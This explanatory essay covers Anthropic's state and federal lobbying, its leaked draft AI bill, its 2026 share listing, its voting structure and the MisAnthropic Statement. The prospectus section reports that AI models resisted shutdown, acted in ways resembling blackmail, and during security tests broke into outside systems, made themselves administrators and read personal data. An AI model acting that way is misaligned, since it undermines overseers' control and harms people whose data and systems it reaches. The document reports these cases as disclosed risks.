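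Anthropic has not supported every state bill. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark called parts of New York's RAISE Act too broad and unclear, and worried about fines on smaller companies, although the bill covered only developers that had spent over $100 million on training. A year later the company was pushing some states to go further than California. Amodei says it sought stronger laws in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing what he calls the country's strongest law, in Illinois. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that OpenAI objected to the Massachusetts bill's AI provisions and suggested a requirement closer to the Illinois one.

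### Sacks's accusation and the campaign money

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation against Anthropic. On 14 October 2025, two weeks after SB 53 became law, he replied to Clark's essay about his fear of AI by saying that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

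Amodei answered a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because they were among its most important customers, and that it would prefer a single federal standard.

Sacks was right that Anthropic was helping to spread state laws, as Amodei's later account confirms. He was much less convincing about start-ups, since few of them earn close to the $500 million threshold. A more plausible complaint is that the laws are based on the existing practices of the companies that helped to write them, so a rival that grows past the threshold must adopt a system Anthropic already has.

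The dispute was partly about who should write the rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ban on enforcing nearly all state AI laws, but Congress later dropped it from that year's budget bill, as LawAI, a legal research institute, explains. Amodei had opposed the proposed ten-year ban in the New York Times that June and asked for a federal transparency law, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Republicans tried again in November by adding a ban to a defence bill.

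Both sides then spent money on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws, started in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who gave as an individual. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and is led by the former congressmen Brad Carson and Chris Stewart.

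Campaign money can serve a principle or a business plan, so these gifts are weak evidence of motive. They do show that people who made fortunes from frontier AI were paying to elect politicians with opposing views on regulating it. Anthropic's funding also did not guarantee full agreement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Carson called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" in June 2026. A few months later, Anthropic circulated a bill that would have overridden several of them.

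### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Politico published that confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, the draft was last edited on 29 September, about two weeks after Amodei called for AI development to slow down. It combined a threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations with a $500 million revenue test.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills would require independent evaluators to check companies' models for catastrophic risks. In the most detailed criticism, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Transformer, 2026), Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. They only had to register with the Commerce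 Department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A ban on fees that depend on results would not prevent this, because a company could hire a different evaluator the following year. The House draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed gave officials more control. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would require auditors to report to the director of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre twice a year and whenever the director asked.

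The clause on blocking a model drew the angriest response. The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue an order, which according to Rijo could halt the model for 45 days.

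If an evaluator found that a new model gave detailed help with making a dangerous virus, and the risk was imminent, the evaluator would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Officials would then prepare a separate case for the court, which would owe no deference to them or to the evaluator. The judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

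Anthropic's draft would also have overridden the main frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, while leaving child-safety laws alone. The FRONTIER Act did much the same, as did the earlier House draft. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the House draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state laws. Anthropic's draft went further and would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It also gave the Commerce Department no power to raise standards later, so raising them would have required another act of Congress.

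Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on the risks of automated AI research, but he still concluded that Anthropic's business interests had won. His article is some evidence against the view that the effective altruist network works for Anthropic, since Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

### What Anthropic said about the draft

Anthropic initially defended the draft. A spokesperson told Politico that it represented proposals the company had made since June, and that "these are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

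Days later Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, published a longer reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas drafted as a bill. The risk thresholds came from California law, and he accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He also promised to revise the clause on state laws, which he called "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic had said in June, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that federal law should override state law only in a "surgical" way, so the draft was broader than the company's own policy.

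Cimino conceded less on blocking models. He compared the proposed court order to emergency orders over workplace or chemical dangers, and said courts should guard such a large power against abuse. Mowshowitz objects that a factory accident is limited in a way that losing control of an AI system may not be. He would let officials block a model first, then give the company a fast court hearing.

His proposal is better if the risks are as serious as Anthropic says. A mistaken order would cost a company weeks of sales, and a court could shorten that time, but nobody can take back an escaped model or a released virus. Anthropic has reason to fear hostile officials, but the fast hearing would address most of that concern.

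Accounts also differ on what powers the government would have kept. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model, while Cimino said it left export controls and other national security powers in place. Both accounts could be true if the draft is read narrowly, but a judge might have to decide which was right.

In December Amodei took responsibility for the affair and said he had never read the text, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. He said that for a real attempt he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. This account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first statement. Lawmakers can copy language from a company's draft whether or not its chief executive has read it, and Anthropic's lobbyists must have known this when they shared theirs.

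### What Anthropic's stance has cost it

The strongest case on Amodei's list of costly acts is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million. Officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and did so in February 2026, which put at risk its sales to every company that also worked for the military. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In June Anthropic was still fighting the label in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

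Anthropic knew what it was likely to lose, so its stand against the Pentagon counts as a costly signal. The company gained some public sympathy and many new users, but hardly enough to make the dispute an obvious commercial plan. The dispute is also evidence against a simple account of regulatory capture, because a company that wants favours from federal regulators doesn't usually antagonise the administration that appoints them. Even so, a company can stand up to the Pentagon and still seek favourable rules for its own models.

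The export controls of summer 2026 are different because Anthropic did not choose them. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic took its most advanced models offline for everyone until 1 July. Losing nearly three weeks of sales shows how exposed the company is to officials' decisions, but not what it would willingly give up. Earlier in June, it had called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models. After the order, it protested that they should use such a power only through a fair and transparent process. Hashim sees the draft bill as the work of a company that had suffered from a "capricious executive branch" and wanted protection. That motive explains the bill's demanding court procedure at least as well as a plan to shut out competitors does.

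Anthropic lists regulation as a business risk in its prospectus. Lansing quotes a passage in which the company says the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Companies have legal reasons to mention every conceivable risk, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic is making a sacrifice, but a company that expected the rules to protect it wouldn't describe them this way.

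### Too much regulation and too little

Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, while Calvin and Hashim accused it of wanting too little. The MisAnthropic Statement, a public attack on the company, also accuses it of self-serving lobbying. After Amodei's post in December, 凤凰网 reported that some critics said his real aim was to suppress open models that threaten his sales. Others had said the same in the summer, when Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of extracting information from its models.

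Both sets of critics could be partly right if Anthropic favours rules that are easy for a large, careful developer to follow and resists those that could stop it from selling a model, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that its position is a fair middle. The negotiations over a Senate bill fit that description. According to Punchbowl's sources, as relayed by the news service Newsquawk, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to an agreement when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted companies to publish the risks of their systems, which it already does, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

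Amodei's more recent proposals would cost Anthropic more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for laws that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and a speed limit can help a leader keep its lead. But it would also limit Anthropic's most valuable product, and it would be a strange thing to request if the company expected to pull further ahead, because it would help competitors such as OpenAI.

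The proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Anthropic has therefore given up little so far by supporting them. The company would give much better evidence of its sincerity by backing a bill that Congress might pass and that would let officials quickly halt one of Anthropic's own models.

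## Anthropic's stock market listing and the MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, so it had to explain its mission of protecting humanity to investors who mainly wanted a return. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies bought a further $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

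Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). That made the company worth about $1.76 trillion. The latest figure, from Dina's report on the first week of trading, was $1.6 trillion.

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, about 90 public figures called the company reckless. Many of them came from the movement that had supplied its first staff and investors.

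### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the preliminary prospectus it filed on 26 October, states on its cover that Anthropic exists in law to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term good of humanity. This is mostly a promise to serve everyone. The phrase "long-term" may appeal to longtermists, but it doesn't rank future people above present ones.

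In the risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists what could go wrong, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model found a password, made itself an administrator and read someone's personal information. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

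Anthropic's risk warnings were unusually long, even for a prospectus. Lawyers tend to include every conceivable danger, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about. In a September draft, Anthropic's warnings took up roughly 80 of 261 pages, nearly twice the space given to describing its business. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used about 38 of 277 pages for its warnings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

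Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of stock market listings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the same document played the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. Both are right, because they are making different comparisons. No normal company warns that its products might end humanity, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just put the chance of that above 10% within a decade. The passages that the press quoted disclose the risk, but not that a senior employee thinks it is that large.

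Anthropic also presented safety as good business. It wrote that building "reliable, trustworthy and secure AI systems" was a collective responsibility, and "that the market will reward it". This is believable for reliability in daily use, since a bank or a drug company has obvious reasons to pay for a model that doesn't leak data or act without permission. Those customers have much less reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would hurt everyone equally, whichever company they bought from. Anthropic admitted that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and did not disclose how much it spent. The only figure it had given was for a sample week in July, when about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety.

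Anthropic's plans make that figure more worrying. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Amodei has asked Congress to limit recursive self-improvement. That request is consistent with Anthropic pursuing it if no company can safely stop alone, which Anthropic has argued since it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

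Anthropic's contracts make stopping even harder. By early November, it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, and at that rate the commitments would take all its revenue for about 13 years. Anthropic expects its revenue to grow well beyond that rate, since it had risen more than twelvefold in a year. But some of the contracts require minimum payments however little customers buy, so a long pause could leave Anthropic paying for computing power that brings in no revenue.

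### Who elects the directors

Anthropic divides its stock into five classes, three of which carry votes but no right to any of the profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
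| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it choose four of the seven directors. The founders hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares exist. This lets them elect the other three directors and decide most questions put to shareholders. They also own about 240 million Class A shares each, roughly a tenth of the company in total, and will keep their voting majority even after giving most of those shares away.

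Founders often use dual-class shares to keep control. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The trust is unusual because its members have no financial stake in the company.

The founders vote their share as a group. If most of them can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. This voting share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three sections with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. From then on, the trust would be the most powerful body in the company.

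For now the trust is less secure than its four seats suggest. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. Before the listing, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no way in the company's charter for other shareholders to overrule the trust, and guessed that the trust's own agreement contained one. That agreement is not public, so outsiders can't read the full terms on which the trust holds its power.

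The employees' role here resembles that of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, who defeated the board by threatening to resign. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote on some matters they might otherwise settle by making the same threat. They know the company's work better than any trustee, but most of them also own shares.

On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic listed AI safety first among the fields its trustees were meant to know, but none of the four trustees in office made a career in it. They come from global health, national security, central banking and astrophysics. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Two directors sit on the board's safety and risk committee. One is the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and the other is a former official in Donald Trump's White House.

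### If a dangerous model would earn $6 billion

Suppose Anthropic's tests suggest that a new model could help a small gang shut down hospital computer networks. Better safeguards would take three months to build, and waiting would cost $6 billion in sales.

Executives would make the first decision on a release, and Anthropic's scaling policy would not oblige them to wait if they were in a close race with careless rivals. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such a release.

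The directors could still overrule the executives, as any company's directors can. As directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), they would have to balance the shareholders' $6 billion against the patients' safety and the company's stated purpose. OpenAI's directors must ignore lost sales when they decide a question of safety, a rule that California's attorney general insisted on. OpenAI's safety committee also has explicit authority to halt a release. On this one point, OpenAI has accepted tighter written limits than Anthropic, though its two boards share members, which weakens those limits.

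A divided board might not be able to act. In early October Anthropic had six directors, because one of the trust's four seats was empty. If the trust's three directors had wanted to wait and the other three had wanted to release the model, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken the tie over his own decision. Those were the rules before the listing, and filling the fourth seat would give the trust's directors a majority.

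The trust could not directly order a delay. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing explicitly denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and under the scaling policy they must approve certain risk reports. Their real power is to dismiss the directors they appointed and choose others who would vote to wait. That might take weeks, and the model could be on sale by then. The founders and employees might also overrule the trust. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which is too strong as a general description.

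Public shareholders could complain but not win a vote.

The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue over the mission, because the threshold fell from 2% of the shares to $2 million worth. In May, when Anthropic was private and worth $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion. At the first day's closing price, anyone with about 20,600 shares could sue. They would probably lose, because Delaware law protects a decision that directors made on good information and without a personal interest, unless nobody of sound judgement would have approved it. The law would also protect directors who decided to wait if shareholders who wanted the $6 billion sued them.

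The hospitals and their patients could not sue over the mission, but they could bring an ordinary claim for damages after the gang had attacked and harmed them. California's attorney general could seek fines if Anthropic had broken its published safety framework. Investors could sue if Anthropic had lied in the prospectus, but it warned them that its models might "advance more rapidly" than its ability to make them safe, which would make such a claim harder to win.

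So the structure protects Anthropic's managers well against investors who want them to move faster, but it gives other people much less power to slow the managers down if they want to move fast.

### How much leeway the company has

The experts the Associated Press interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said Anthropic had left itself wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Auditors can check a company's profit, but they can't check whether a model release was good for humanity over the long term. The directors who judge that question also approved the release.

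Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example of when leeway is useful. Suppose Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. He offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth, so they had a duty to shareholders to sell. Directors of a PBC could have weighed other considerations and refused. Anthropic's directors would have the same freedom if a government or a reckless competitor tried to buy the company at a high price, and this may be the best argument for the PBC form.

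The same discretion would let directors release a risky model and describe the decision as a benefit to humanity. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". She wondered whether competition from Chinese models that answer almost any question would make American companies reconsider their safeguards. The other listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, offer little precedent because they are far smaller and their products don't raise similar fears.

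Frazier considers the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments he has seen in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have kept out people who didn't care about the mission, but also people who would have stood up to the founders.

### The public benefit fund

Before the listing, Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. At the first closing price, the shares were worth about $82 billion, roughly twenty times what Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had given away through Coefficient Giving by late 2025.

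This is a large gift, and it reduced the value of everyone else's shares, but it does very little as a safeguard. Class N shares carry no votes, so the fund can't use them to influence the company, and Anthropic owns the fund. As Kahn points out, the fund is separate from the LTBT. It also has more to give away when Anthropic's share price is high. The fund could do a great deal for displaced workers or sick people without changing the risk from Anthropic's models.

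### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning about extinction, while Anthropic was drafting its warnings to investors. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI. He meant that nobody at the company knew how to make an AI far more intelligent than people reliably do what people intend.

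The two men agreed about the danger, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. Coxon's resignation is some evidence that he meant what he wrote, since he gave up a job at a company about to list its shares. Hubinger's decision to stay doesn't show that he was insincere. If he believes somebody will build superintelligence anyway, he has a reason to work on the unsolved problem where the most powerful models are. Anthropic's founders made the same argument in 2021.

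The State of AI argued that for five years existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart from its competitors. For the listing, Anthropic had to put its beliefs about risk into a document that its officers and directors would sign, and investors could sue if it misled them. That makes the document a good test of whether the warnings were only a sales pitch. Anthropic kept the word "existential" when a mistake could be expensive, though Mowshowitz says it used the word sparingly. He also thinks the company played down how much it was willing to sacrifice for safety in order to sound like a normal business.

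### Accelerationists and pause campaigners on one list

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also say the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of a "reckless attempt to amass power" while claiming to act for everyone's benefit.

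Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety signed the MisAnthropic Statement, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to his organisation. Three years earlier, the center had published the one-sentence warning about extinction that Amodei signed. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose chair, president and head of government affairs all signed the statement attacking the company. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and several leaders of PauseAI also signed it.

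They signed alongside people who disagree with them about almost everything else. One was Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who helped start effective accelerationism. Another was Émile Torres, who signed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". The TESCREAL acronym was coined to criticise some of the other signatories. The list also included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the novelist Joanne Harris, the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and a former prime minister of Nepal.

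The signatories are so varied that it is hard to dismiss them as one faction with a grudge, but they could agree partly because the statement contains so few demands. Soares wants to stop the race that Verdon wants to speed up, and no law could satisfy both. The 2023 warning also attracted a broad group by leaving out specific proposals. Some signatories have commercial interests, though these don't make the charges false. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes the open models that some safety laws would restrict, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct competitor to Anthropic.

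The charge about racing has the best support, since Mowshowitz found the plan for recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's own filing. It applies equally to Anthropic's rivals, as the statement's introduction concedes. The signatories single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". They have a point, since a company that asks for trust on those grounds should expect people to check. But in 2025 two groups of outside graders ranked Anthropic first or joint first for safety, while judging it far from adequate. A reader who learns only that it is "not a safe AI company" might therefore wrongly conclude that its competitors are safer.

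"Quietly" is the least fair word in the MisAnthropic Statement, because Anthropic published the rewrite of its scaling policy, including the removal of its general promise to stop, and Holden Karnofsky defended it at length. Critics can still call the change a broken promise. The complaint about lobbying is stronger, because Anthropic circulated its draft federal bill in confidence and the public saw it only after a leak.

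On the day trading began, opponents of the company held a protest, and Moskovitz made his own call for a slowdown.

### Who did not sign

Hendrycks has claimed that some groups stayed off the list because they feared losing funding. That fear would be reasonable, since Anthropic's founders and employees may soon donate large sums, and the stock market listing put a market price on the shares they had promised to give.

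His claim is difficult to check because a group that is afraid to sign is unlikely to say so publicly. The list gives it only mixed support. Nobody from Epoch AI, which accepts money from the large laboratories, is on the list, and that fits the claim. But nobody from METR is on it either, and METR has strict rules against accepting such money. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, so it had a good reason not to sign an attack on a company it has to assess fairly. Other groups may have thought the text was wrong or would help less careful companies.

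### Anthropic's defence and its friendlier critics

Amodei had already given Anthropic's defence against the main charges in October, when he told Nathan Calvin that its strategy requires flexible rules and that it has made real sacrifices for safety. He later partly conceded the criticism of its lobbying by taking responsibility for the draft bill.

This is a fair reply to the signatories' suggestion that safety is only branding. It doesn't answer the charge about racing, since Amodei agrees that the race is dangerous but disagrees with his critics about whether Anthropic's participation helps.

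Mowshowitz has credited Anthropic with substantial sacrifices, and his criticism of the filing is in some ways more awkward for the company than the statement is. If he is right that Anthropic would give up more for safety than it told investors, people who bought shares at $83 in a company that sounded mostly normal may feel misled when it does. If the cautious wording instead describes what Anthropic will do, employees and former allies who relied on its warmer promises have more reason to be disappointed. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by telling investors which profits it expected to give up, and under what conditions.
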